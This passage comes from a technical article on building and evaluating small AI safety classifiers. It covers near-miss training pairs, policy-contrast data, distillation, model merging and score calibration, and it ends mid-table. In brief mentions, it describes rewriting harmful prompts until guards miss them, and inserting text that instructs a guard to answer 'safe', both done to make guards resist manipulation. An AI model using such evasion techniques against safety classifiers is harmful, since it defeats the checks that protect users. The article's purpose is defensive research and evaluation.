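Near-miss pairs predate Llama Guard. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton revised labelled documents to flip the correct label while keeping most of the text the same. In a film review, for example, "a delightful two hours" might become "a tedious two hours". According to the summary in *HaloGuard 1.0*, classifiers trained on one version of the documents, original or revised, failed on the other.

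Gardner, Artzi and colleagues made similar edits to test data in the same year and called the results contrast sets. These can show that a classifier is worse than its score on an ordinary test suggests. Suppose a contrast set has 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless text that contain the same alarming word. A guard that flags every text with an alarming word classifies 100 of the 200 texts correctly, but it never gets both texts in a pair right.

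Both papers dealt with general language tasks such as judging sentiment, and pairs may not always help on new kinds of text. A pair removes only the shortcuts that its author thought of. If every harmless prompt about accelerants comes from an investigator, the word "investigator" becomes a new shortcut. The model may also learn to attend only to the kinds of phrase editors usually change, and miss a harmful request that differs from a harmless one in some other way.

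### Keeping the text and changing the question

The Shieldstral classifier answers yes/no questions about a piece of content, so changing only the question can create a near miss. *Shieldstral* describes a taxonomy with 11 broad classes and 73 narrow categories at the lowest level. A language model received a harmless text, a target category and a sibling category under the same parent. It had to rewrite the text to violate the target category but not the sibling, and write one question about each category.

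In an invented example, the harmless text is "I can't wait to see everyone's costumes at the school fair." The target category is insults against an individual, and the sibling category is insults against a religious group. The model rewrites the text as "I can't wait to laugh at Dan's pathetic costume at the school fair." This one rewrite yields four training samples.

| Question | Where it comes from | Target |
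|---|---|---|
| Does this text insult a particular person? | Target category | yes |
| Does this text contain insults? | Parent of the target category | yes |
| Does this text contain hate, discrimination or harassment? | Broad class | yes |
| Does this text insult people because of their religion? | Sibling category | no |

The document is the same in every row, so the model has to compare it with the question to separate "yes" from "no". Recognizing that the text is unpleasant isn't enough, because it is equally unpleasant in the last row. The extra "yes" samples come from the taxonomy, because a text that violates a narrow category also violates every category above it. They need no further calls to the language model, and they prepare Shieldstral for operators who ask both broad and narrow questions.

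Mistral's team applied the same idea to existing data. A text that attacks one group can serve as a "no" sample for a question about attacks on another group. Images are harder to rewrite than text, so the team varied the questions instead, using a language model to write about 2,000 of them. About 30% are inverted, such as "Is this image safe from violence?" The correct answer for a violent image therefore depends on how the question is worded, which should discourage the model from answering "yes" whenever it detects violence.

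Every rewritten text in this set violates some category, so Shieldstral learns from the pairs which rule a text breaks. It still has to learn from the public datasets how to tell a harmful text from a harmless one on the same subject. This may partly explain why the generated samples greatly improved the model's results on a test of closely related categories but slightly lowered its F1 on Aegis v2.

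The accuracy of the labels also depends on how well the language model followed its instructions. If a rewrite mocked Dan's costume for being religious dress, the "no" in the last row would be wrong. The paper describes a second model that checks the pairs in Mistral's own test set, but it doesn't mention a similar check for the 4.4 million generated training samples.

### Keeping the content and changing the policy

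Shieldstral rarely trains on the same text under both strict and lenient instructions. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built their whole training set around such conflicts, a method they call Contradictory Example Training. CoPE is a guard from Zentropi with 9 billion parameters, which isn't small by the usual measure, but nothing in the method requires a model that large.

For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they then made three to five smaller changes to each of these policies, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. One starting policy could produce 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same texts. For example, the invented comment "People from Northville can't drive" breaks a policy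 that protects people from every town, but not one that protects only race and religion. A model has to read the policy to get both labels right, because it can't work them out from the comment alone or from a general sense of what is offensive.

The method needs policies that give a definite answer. A policy such as "Prohibit offensive content" would let the model rely on its general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore had a language model reword each policy, used an AI labelling tool to apply both versions, and reviewed by hand only the texts that received different labels. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They describe this standard as agreement among human readers, but their procedure mainly compares two runs of the same tool. The tool could give a text the same wrong label under both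 versions, and nobody would review that text.

CoPE reached an F1 of 91 on the team's own hate-speech test, compared with 87 for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI. Its F1 on harassment was lower, at 73. The team didn't compare CoPE with the same base model trained without the conflicting policies, so the results can't isolate what the conflicts contributed. Zentropi still credited the method in October 2026, when its newest model scored 0.766 on the company's own test of policy-following, compared with 0.634 for the previous model, but the newer model had also trained on more subjects.

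*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the pairs, though with images. A policy for medical education may permit a nude image that a policy for a family website blocks. To label such cases consistently, the team had three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a medical setting, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Software then applied each policy's rules to those facts, so an image's label could change between two policies only because the rules differed.

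The team first trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to follow policies in general. They then trained them on matched prompts in which one policy blocks an image and the other permits it. Besides the usual loss on each answer, they added a penalty that compares the two prompts:

pair loss = max(0, *m* − (*s*_block − *s*_permit))

Here *s*_block and *s*_permit are the model's raw scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and *m* is the minimum gap the team wants between them. Suppose *m* is 1. If *s*_block is 2.0 and *s*_permit is 1.8, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8. If they are 2.2 and 0.9, the gap exceeds 1 and the penalty is zero. If the model's score depends on nudity but not on the policy, both prompts get the same score and the penalty is 1.

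Adding near-miss examples to the training data can make a guard worse if training doesn't include the pair loss. After the general training, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models had average F1 scores of 65.8 and 72.9. Further training lowered these to 56.1 and 59.2 without the pair loss and raised them to 66.7 and 76.9 with it. This may apply mainly to short periods of extra training, since the team used only 3,816 boundary examples. Shieldstral was trained on millions of contrasting samples with an ordinary loss and did improve at telling categories apart.

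The team also tested policies that the models had never trained on. The following are F1 scores.

| Model | Training | Familiar policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | General only | 85.2 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | General, then pairs | 85.6 | 47.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | General only | 87.8 | 57.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | General, then pairs | 86.8 | 67.0 |

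The pairs helped the larger model with new policies but made almost no difference to the smaller one. Song and colleagues also measured how often a model got both sides of a pair right, averaged over groups of prompts about the same image and risk. On new policies, this score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 for the larger model and fell from 52.2 to 50.5 for the smaller one. The experiment covered only two sizes and one family of base models, so the difference could be a quirk of the experiment. But it is a reason not to assume a small guard will generalize from pairs as well as a larger one.

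### Keeping the topic and changing the intent

HaloGuard's makers created near misses by keeping the topic and the alarming words and changing what the user wants. They couldn't change the question instead, because HaloGuard's policy is fixed. Each harmful subcategory in the policy files has a benign counterpart, which *HaloGuard 1.0* calls a mirror. The software that assembles the corpus treats a missing mirror as an error.

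The shared words and likely confusions listed in the policy files determine what the mirror should look like. For the choice of an accelerant, a pair might be:

- Harmful: "Which accelerant should I use to burn down my landlord's garage?"
- Harmless: "Which accelerants do investigators find most often after garage fires, and how do labs identify them?"

The harmless prompt takes a forensic angle. HaloGuard's engineers allow nine angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. The same topic could lead to a question about sentencing for arson or about the origin of the word "arson". Each mirror also names four to six real things to build on, such as laws, court cases, agencies or incidents. The engineers checked these references by web search and corrected the roughly 3% that were wrong.

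These pairs are less tightly matched than the edited documents of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. The engineers chose this because they wanted harmless prompts that a real person might send. But the looser matching undercuts their claim that a model can tell the two sides apart only by intent. In the garage example, "investigators" and "labs" occur only in the harmless prompt. All nine angles sound scholarly or official, so a guard could learn that a reference to a law or a study makes a prompt safe. It would then pass a harmful request presented as research.

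The engineers took two precautions against this. They instructed the generator to reject harmful requests that merely have a fictional or historical setting. They also applied the same disguises, such as role-play or a claim of authority, to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the disguise does not predict the label.

A guard can't observe intent. An arsonist who wants to avoid getting caught could ask the harmless question above, word for word. The guard can judge only what the prompt asks for and how useful a direct answer would be to someone who meant harm. For the same reason, HaloGuard's policies leave little room for harmless prompts about chemical weapons and much more for prompts about subjects such as drugs and fraud, which people have many legitimate reasons to ask about. The policy on violence also allows figures of speech such as "crush the competition", an exception that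 the chemical weapons policy doesn't make.

The engineers report no version of HaloGuard trained without the mirrors, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much the mirrors contributed. Some evidence for such pairs comes from images. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing model to remove whatever made an image unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture, while leaving the rest alone. They started with unsafe images because these usually have one offending feature, whereas there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe.

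They then trained very small classifiers, each a single layer on top of an existing image encoder, with only 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited images improved results on ordinary photographs the classifiers hadn't trained on. Part of the gain may come from having more images, and the advantage could shrink with a larger training set. Still, the result suggests that pairs help most when a team has very few examples, because a small sample contains many accidental differences between the safe and unsafe images.

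### False alarms near the boundary and on ordinary traffic

Near-miss pairs address only boundary false positives, where the guard flags a harmless prompt that closely resembles a harmful one, such as a clinician's question about eating disorders. HaloGuard's engineers distinguish these from baseline false positives, where the guard flags an everyday request that isn't close to any harmful subject. For example, a guard that has learned to associate an aggressive tone with harm might flag a grumpy message about a broken printer.

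The two need different training data. More questions about fire investigation won't help the guard classify the printer example, and ordinary office messages won't help it recognize that a question about accelerants can be harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore divides its corpus into three parts.

| Part of the corpus | Records | Share | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | Teaching the guard what to flag |
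| Harmless, near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | Reducing boundary false positives |
| Harmless, ordinary | 216,137 | 17.2% | Reducing baseline false positives |

Almost half of the corpus is harmless prompts near a boundary, a far larger share than they could have in real traffic. A guard has its highest error rate on these prompts, but they may not cause most of its false alarms. If 2,000 of 100,000 harmless requests are near a boundary, and the guard flags 15% of those and 0.5% of the other 98,000, it raises 300 false alarms near the boundary and 490 on ordinary traffic. A team that tests only on near-miss prompts would miss the false alarms on ordinary traffic.

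The engineers steered many of the ordinary prompts towards words that also occur in harmful prompts, and they included innocent uses of role-play and claimed authority. If role-play appeared mainly in harmful requests in the training data, the guard could flag someone who asks a chatbot to play a pirate.

In an early version of HaloGuard's multilingual data, the engineers had translated only the harmful prompts, so the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The engineers then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair, but this only partly fixed the false positives. In a later test by language group, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones.

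The engineers blame a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but their figures don't support this well. Harmful prompts make up 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data and only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false-positive rate was 22.5%. The two groups also have almost identical shares of ordinary prompts, at about 21%. Something other than the mix of prompts must account for most of the difference. Poorer translations or a base model that is weaker in these languages seem like better explanations to check first.

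### Checking the pairs

A faulty pair does more damage than most faulty examples because it lies at the boundary the guard is learning. The most serious fault occurs when rewriting adds harmful detail to a harmless prompt. For example, a few careless rewrites could turn a question about how investigators identify an accelerant into a request for one they can't identify. If the prompt is still labelled "harmless", the guard learns to allow such requests. HaloGuard's pipeline therefore rejects or rewrites harmless prompts that contain usable instructions. A harmless prompt can also become so general that it no longer resembles its harmful counterpart, and then it teaches the guard nothing about the boundary.

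Harmful examples can be faulty too, because a language model may refuse to write or translate a harmful prompt. If the pipeline stores the refusal as the prompt, the guard may learn to classify "I can't help with that" as a harmful request. HaloGuard's engineers first noticed the problem in translated data, when a refusal in Swahili got past a filter that looked for English phrases. They now compare the meaning of each translation with a set of known refusals in several languages.

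The engineers also used a model to check that translations of harmful prompts hadn't softened the request. In Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found to be accurate, so they switched it off for Amharic and several other African languages. Without that review, they would have discarded nearly all of their harmful Amharic prompts and kept the harmless prompt from each pair.

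Both prompts in a pair should also share a style. If the harmful prompts are short and rude and the harmless ones are long and polite, the guard can separate them by length and tone rather than by content. HaloGuard's generator writes both prompts together and imitates the same real message in each. The engineers found that language models tend to write longer prompts than requested, so they adjusted the requested lengths.

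The harmful and harmless prompts still differ in form. In the published policy file on violence, the harmful subcategory on accelerants combines three kinds of request, three levels of detail and three formats, for a total of 27 combinations. The harmless subcategory on business idioms has only two combinations, both direct requests for an overview. The disguises that the engineers add to both sides may offset some of this difference. One easy test would be to train a simple classifier on only length, punctuation and layout. If it can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones much better than chance, the form of the prompts reveals their labels.

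SafetyPairs has a similar weakness, because every edited image is safe and a classifier could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. This can't explain the improvement that Helbling and colleagues found, since they tested the classifiers on unedited images. The editing was also unreliable. The team screened each edited image automatically using about five yes/no questions, such as whether a flag in the background still looked the same, and rejected 72% of the edits. They then rejected 23% of the remainder by hand, which left about one edit in five. The manual rejections suggest that a team relying only on the automatic check would have kept many bad pairs.

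Finally, a pair and all its variants have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. HaloGuard's engineers group the original prompt, its mirror, the disguised versions and the translations by concept, and assign each whole group to training, evaluation or testing. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't be enough, because the variants are all different strings. A translation of a training prompt in the test data would inflate the score. A mirror separated from its original could raise or lower the score. For example, a guard that had memorized the topic as harmful would get the harmless version wrong.

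Guards that follow a supplied policy should be tested on unfamiliar policies as well as unfamiliar texts. Chakrabarti and colleagues set aside some texts and a random selection of policies for testing CoPE. But many of their policies differ from one another by a single group or definition, so a policy in the test set probably closely resembled some in the training data. Results on Ethos, an outside hate-speech benchmark, better indicate how CoPE handles an unfamiliar policy. Its F1 there was 84, seven points lower than on the team's own hate-speech test. GPT-4o also scored 84 on Ethos, but its drop was only three points.

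## Training the model and measuring what each kind of data adds

Once the data is ready, training a small safety classifier is fairly routine. A team picks a pretrained model, decides how much of it to change, and trains it on the examples for a few passes. Finding out which data improved the classifier is much harder. The usual method is an ablation, in which researchers train the same model again without one kind of data and compare the scores.

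### Changing the whole model or a small part of it

Mistral's team built Shieldstral from Ministral-3B, a general language model that also accepts images. Every training sample ends in "yes" or "no", and the cross-entropy loss depends only on that one token.

Full fine-tuning would adjust every parameter to reduce this loss. The team instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains a tall, narrow matrix *B* and a short, wide matrix *A*. The adapted model then uses

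*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Their product has the same dimensions as *W* but can represent only fairly simple changes, which is what "low-rank" means. LoRA saves memory because training software stores extra data for every number it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts far fewer numbers. Engineers can add the correction to *W* after training, so the finished guard is no slower.

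*Shieldstral* also compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. On validation data from Aegis v2, the fully fine-tuned model had an F1 of 87.8 and the LoRA model had 87.1. On the team's own test of narrow categories, LoRA was ahead by 84.4 to 83.9. The team saw no significant difference and kept LoRA because it takes less compute. The paper gives one result per method, so gaps this small could easily be chance. Learning to give yes/no answers is also a modest change for a language model, so the result may not carry over to guards with more complicated outputs.

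HaloGuard has a more complicated output, one of 75 labels, and its engineers fine-tuned every parameter. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports three passes through 1,227,290 training records on two H100s, a type of data-centre graphics card. This took 8 hours for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 31 hours for the 4-billion one, or 16 and 62 card-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per card-hour, the two runs would cost about $48 and $186. That excludes failed runs and the work of generating the data, which probably cost far more.

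To avoid wasting computation on short prompts, the software packs several into one sequence of up to 1,200 tokens. The report's text gives 703,815 packed sequences for the smaller model, but its table of settings lists 452,180. The difference would matter to anyone repeating the work, because with 128 sequences per update, training would take about 16,500 updates by the first count and 10,600 by the second.

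### Learning from a larger guard

A team can also train a small guard to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the teacher. The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters. Its loss had two parts:

loss = (1 − *λ*) × KL(teacher, student) + *λ* × cross-entropy(label, student)

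The cross-entropy compares the student's score with the dataset's label. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. If the teacher scores a prompt 0.9 and the student scores it 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The team set *λ* to 0.5, so the two terms had equal weight.

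Lee and colleagues got their best distillation results by rounding the teacher's scores to 0 or 1. This gives up one advantage of distillation, which is that a score of 0.9 contains more information than the label "unsafe". With rounded scores, the student is trained on the teacher's labels but not on its confidence in them.

The student trained on WildGuard's training data, first alone and then with additions. One addition was copies of existing examples with some words swapped, inserted or deleted. Another was 100,000 harmful prompts written by a 2-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt appeared with a refusal, with a harmful response and with no response, and the teacher labelled all of these examples. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds, while F1 depends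 on a single threshold.

| Model | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, the teacher | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Student, WildGuard data only | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Student, plus altered copies | 71.3 | 81.6 |
| Student, plus generated prompts | 73.6 | 83.6 |

The student outperformed its teacher, Llama Guard, before it was trained on any generated prompts, probably because half of its loss came from WildGuard's labels. It seems to have learned WildGuard's policy more than Llama Guard's, since its F1 was closer to WildGuard's on both benchmarks. On OpenAI Moderation, the student scored 70.9, WildGuard 72.7 and Llama Guard 80.6. On ToxicChat, the student scored 61.2, WildGuard 65.5 and Llama Guard 48.6.

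The generated prompts added 0.8 points of F1 and 4.0 of AUPRC. Altered copies of old examples raised AUPRC by half as much and lowered F1. The gain from generated prompts came entirely from the two benchmarks that test prompts alone, where AUPRC rose by 9.2 and 7.2 points. On the two that test responses, it rose by 0.4 and fell by 0.7, so there is no sign that training on opposite responses to the same prompt helped the student model classify responses. The gain more likely came from greater variety, since a clustering program found 332 groups of prompts in the enlarged dataset and 65 in the original. AUPRC kept rising as the team increased the number of generated prompts from 20,000 to 100,000, though each increase helped less than the one before.

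Lee and colleagues also compared three student encoders trained on the same data. Each had about 303 million parameters outside the layer that stores the vocabulary. BERT reached an average F1 of 68.6, RoBERTa 70.4 and DeBERTa 73.6. The choice of base model therefore changed F1 by up to 5.0 points, much more than the generated prompts did, and AUPRC by up to 5.3 points. Size mattered too, since the smallest DeBERTa, with 71 million parameters, scored only 64.4. These are older models, but the result is a good reason to be careful when a team credits its data for beating guards built on different base models.

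### Training compact encoders directly

The small encoders GLiGuard and Opir learn from labelled examples without a teacher model's scores. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training data and used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 to add harm categories and jailbreak strategies to the unsafe examples. GLiGuard's loss is the sum of the losses on all its tasks. After seeing too many overconfident predictions in early experiments, the team added a term to the loss that discourages them.

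The GLiGuard ablation tests how the model combines its predictions, not what its training data contributed. Using the safety verdict alone, GLiGuard averaged 87.0 F1 on five prompt benchmarks. Counting a prompt as unsafe whenever GLiGuard also predicted a harm category raised the average to 87.7. This rule raised F1 by 3.2 points on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, and lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation, so it mostly made the guard stricter. The team chose the rule based on its results on the same benchmarks used for the main comparison, which slightly favours GLiGuard. Since they didn't train a version without the extra labels, we can't tell whether learning the categories improved the safety verdict itself.

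GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and WildGuard has 7 billion, but they were trained on the same examples, so their scores allow a rough comparison across model sizes. On the five prompt benchmarks, GLiGuard averaged 87.7 and WildGuard 88.0. Stepanov and Smechov found a wider gap on 12 test sets they chose themselves, where GLiGuard averaged 69.1 and WildGuard 76.5.

Opir has a more elaborate training recipe. A language model wrote 30 prompts for each of the 996 labels in a taxonomy. Software then rewrote harmful prompts until existing guards missed them, and a panel of three language models checked that they were still harmful. The team added generated responses, harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, and parts of the Aegis v2 and WildGuard training data. It also mixed in a general classification dataset so that the encoder would still be able to handle other kinds of labels.

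After three passes through this data, Opir had a short second stage of training on 18,000 examples. In this stage, the software removed some of the available labels, added irrelevant ones, or inserted misleading text such as an instruction to answer "safe". This should prepare the guard for unfamiliar lists of labels and for attempts to manipulate it.

Stepanov and Smechov report no results with any of these ingredients removed. Comparing their two smallest models doesn't isolate the effect of the data either, because the models also have different base encoders. The multilingual model was trained on 531,007 examples and averages 72.0 on the 12 tests, while the English one was trained on 213,809 and averages 62.4.

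### What Shieldstral's ablation reports

Mistral's team measured the effect of its data using a validation set with 52 narrow categories of harm. For each category, a language model wrote texts that violate it and texts that violate a closely related category instead. The guard should answer "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second. Nearly all of the "no" texts are also harmful, so the set tests whether the guard can tell which rule a text breaks, not whether it wrongly flags harmless text.

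| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B, no safety training | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on public data | 62.7 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 77.6 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 86.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The generated data consists of the 4.4 million contrasting samples, and the merged model combines several trained versions, as explained below. Public data accounts for most of the improvement in F1, generated data adds another 23.3 points, and merging adds 4.3, but the other columns support a rather different conclusion.

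The untrained model answered "no" to every question, so its F1 had to be zero. Its accuracy is then just the share of items for which "no" is correct. That means that 37.8% of the items aren't violations of the category in question and 62.2% are. A guard that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 62.2% and a recall of 100%, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.622 × 1 / (0.622 + 1) = 0.767

This useless guard would score about 77, well above the 61.1 of the model trained on public data. That model did learn something, since about 91% of its "yes" answers are right, but F1 rewards frequent "yes" answers on a test where most items are violations. The untrained model's score of zero is also an uninformative starting point, because that model was the base version of Ministral, which hasn't been taught to follow instructions. *Shieldstral* reports no score for the instruction-following version on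 its own.

### The false alarms behind the F1 scores

The paper doesn't list false-positive rates for this test, but they follow approximately from precision and recall. Of 1,000 items, 622 would be violations and 378 would not. For the model trained on public and generated data:

- violations caught = 0.950 × 622 = 591
- items flagged in total = 591 / 0.759 = 779
- false alarms = 779 − 591 = 188
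- FPR = 188 / 378 = 50%

The same steps give the other two rows.

| Model | Violations caught, of 622 | False alarms, of 378 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data | 286 | 29 | 8% |
| Trained on public and generated data | 591 | 188 | 50% |
| Merged model | 533 | 46 | 12% |

These rates are estimates. The accuracies of the three trained models fit a violation share closer to 64%, which would make the rates 8%, 53% and 13%. Either way, the generated data doubled recall and increased false alarms about sixfold. At a threshold of 0.5, the unmerged model wrongly flagged half of the texts that broke only a neighbouring rule.

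Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of "no" items that the guard gets right. It avoids the problem with F1 because always answering "yes" scores only 50%. By this measure, the three models score about 69%, 73% and 87%. Generated data by itself adds only about 4 points and merging adds about 14, so most of the visible improvement comes at the merging step, which looks minor under F1.

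The generated data may still have been useful. A model can rank texts well but give them all scores that are too high, and a higher threshold would then remove many of the false alarms. The paper reports this test's results only at a threshold of 0.5, so we can't tell how much of the problem a different threshold would fix.

An imbalance in the generated data may explain the false alarms. A rewritten text usually yields more "yes" than "no" samples, so a model trained on many such samples could learn that "yes" is usually the right answer to this kind of question. Nobody has tested this, though training on equal numbers of each would be an easy way to do it.

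The false alarms barely show up on Aegis v2, which tests safety in general. The same arithmetic gives an FPR there of about 9% with public data and 10% with generated data added, so a team that checked only a general benchmark would have missed the problem.

### What merging changed

Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one model. Mistral's team gave a weight of 0.6 to the model trained on public and generated data, 0.3 to the model trained on public data, and 0.1 to the instruction-following version of Ministral. This can work because all three come from the same base model, so each parameter in one corresponds to a parameter in the others. In a plain weighted average, a parameter with values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 in the three models would become 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.44.

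The team used a variant called spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. It treats the parameters of two models as arrows *a* and *b* with an angle *θ* between them, and moves a fraction *t* of the way along the arc from one to the other:

merged = [sin((1 − *t*)*θ*) / sin(*θ*)] × *a* + [sin(*tθ*) / sin(*θ*)] × *b*

Interpolating between two weight vectors of equal length along a straight line gives a shorter vector, while SLERP follows an arc that keeps the length the same. If the vectors point in almost the same direction, as they probably do for lightly retrained versions of one model, the result is close to a plain average. SLERP combines only two models at a time, so the team merged them in pairs. Merging requires no further training and the final guard is no larger, but the team had to train two guards first.

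Partial merges help show what each model contributed. Adding only the instruction-following model to the one trained on generated data left the FPR at about 50%. Adding it to the one trained on public data raised recall from 46.0% to 50.7% with almost no change in FPR. The FPR dropped sharply only when the team combined the two safety-trained models. The public-data model had flagged too little and the generated-data model too much, so raising the latter's threshold might have achieved some of that benefit more simply.

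Merging made little difference on Aegis v2, where F1 was 88.5 with public data alone, 87.1 with generated data added, and 88.0 after merging. The merged model had the lowest precision of the three, at 89.7%, but slightly higher recall. On this benchmark, the generated data doesn't help an operator who only needs a general safety verdict, though it helps a lot if the operator wants to ask about narrow categories.

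The team seems to have chosen the merge by comparing results on these same validation sets, which could make the 88.7 slightly too high. But the final model scored 91.3 on a separate test set written by different language models from different starting texts, so the merge doesn't work only on the validation data.

### Separating the pairs from everything else

A more serious weakness of the ablation is that the same language models wrote both the validation set and the generated training data. Mistral's team argues that the gains reflect real generalization, since the two sets use different category names and groupings. That difference rules out simple memorization of the categories, but the guard may still have learned how those particular models write about harm, or how they interpret an instruction to violate one rule and avoid another. The separate test set could have settled this, but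 the paper reports only the final model's score on it, not the scores of the models trained with and without generated data.

The share of violations in the validation set may also indicate a problem with label quality. Violations make up 62% of the items, but the method writes one "yes" text for each "no" text, so they should make up about half. The model that discards mislabelled items may have removed more of the "no" texts. That would happen if the generator often broke the target rule as well when it was meant to break only the neighbouring rule. The generated training samples also depend on the generator's ability to break one rule without the other, but apparently no model checked their labels.

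Even with a perfect validation set, the ablation couldn't isolate the effect of the contrasting pairs, because the generated data also gave Shieldstral more samples, more categories, more varied questions and texts in a new style. Any of these could have raised recall on narrow categories without the pairing.

HaloGuard's engineers ran no ablation of their mirrors. Instead, they say the guard's large leads on ToxicChat and WildGuard's test are what they would expect from such data. But their corpus also included training data from both sources, including 5,082 ToxicChat records, so the guard may have done well because it had trained on similar examples. That is a harder way to explain its strong result on OpenAI Moderation, which isn't among the listed sources, but this result still doesn't separate the effect of the mirrors from that of the rest of a very large corpus.

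The image experiment by Helbling and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether paired examples help, but they added the edited images to the existing ones, so the amount of data changed along with the pairing. Song and colleagues used policy pairs to isolate the effect of a loss function that compares the two sides of a pair, so they did not test whether the pairs themselves help.

A proper test would keep the amount of data fixed. HaloGuard's source data contains 155,769 harmless mirrors. One version of the guard could train on these, a second on as many harmless prompts about the same subjects but not matched to any harmful prompt, and a third on as many everyday prompts. The gap between the first two would measure the effect of matching, and the gap between the last two would measure the effect of covering sensitive subjects. Training each version three times, to average out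 chance, would take nine runs of the 0.8-billion-parameter model. At 16 card-hours per run and the assumed $3 per hour, the training would cost about $430, plus the cost of writing the replacement prompts.

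## Reading out a score and checking its calibration

An operator can use a guard's score to treat obvious violations differently from doubtful ones, but only if they know what a score such as 0.8 means. Few makers of small guards have published the measurements needed to interpret these scores.

### From two logits to one number

Shieldstral's score is the softmax of the logits for "yes" and "no". Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by *e*^(yes logit) gives a shorter form:

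score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit

This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. Only the difference matters, so logits of 12 and 10 give the same score as logits of 2 and 0. The difference *d* is the natural logarithm of the odds, score / (1 − score), so a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "yes".

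The example code in *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model's documentation page, starts from log-probabilities rather than logits. This gives the same score, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each logit. The code looks for "yes" and "no" among the 20 most likely next tokens. If neither is there, the version for the vLLM server software returns 0.5, which the code counts as harmless, and the version for the Transformers library fails with a division-by-zero error.

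A model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" should rarely give much probability to other words. But a team that changes the prompt should also check the combined probability of "yes" and "no", because the score doesn't show it. If "yes" has a probability of 2% and "no" has 1%, the score is 0.67, even though 97% of the probability is on other words.

### Why a score isn't automatically a probability

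Doubling every logit would turn a softmax score of 0.88 into 0.98. The guard would still rank texts in the same order and give the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but 0.88 and 0.98 can't both be the chance of a violation for the same text.

Cross-entropy loss pushes scores towards the share of violations among similar examples. But a model that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce the loss further by enlarging its logits. Raising *d* from 4 to 6 on a correct "yes" cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.002. Long training can therefore make a guard overconfident.

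The mix of training data also affects the scores. If a team includes every "yes" sample three times instead of once, the odds of "yes" that best fit the training data triple for every text, and a text that should score 0.5 scores 0.75. Shieldstral's scores therefore depend partly on how many times Mistral's team repeated its "yes" samples.

Even a guard with perfect scores on its test data can be badly off in production. Suppose half the test items are violations, and that 80% of the items scored 0.8 really are violations. Then the guard moves to a service where only 1% of messages are violations, but the harmful and harmless messages are otherwise like those in the test. The odds change in proportion to the overall odds of a violation:

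new odds = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.04

That is a probability of about 4%. The score still says 0.8.

A score is also specific to one policy. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the documentation page for the smaller HaloGuard model, explains that an insult containing no request scores as nearly safe by design, because the policy covers requests for harmful help. A low score from this model therefore doesn't show that a message is civil.

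### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the guard's confidence, which is the probability of the verdict it gave, so a score of 0.9 and a score of 0.1 both mean a confidence of 0.9. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (items in the bin / all items) × |accuracy − average confidence|

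Suppose a guard classifies 100 items and the evaluator uses five bins of equal width. Confidence in a yes/no verdict can't fall below 0.5, so the lowest two bins are empty.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
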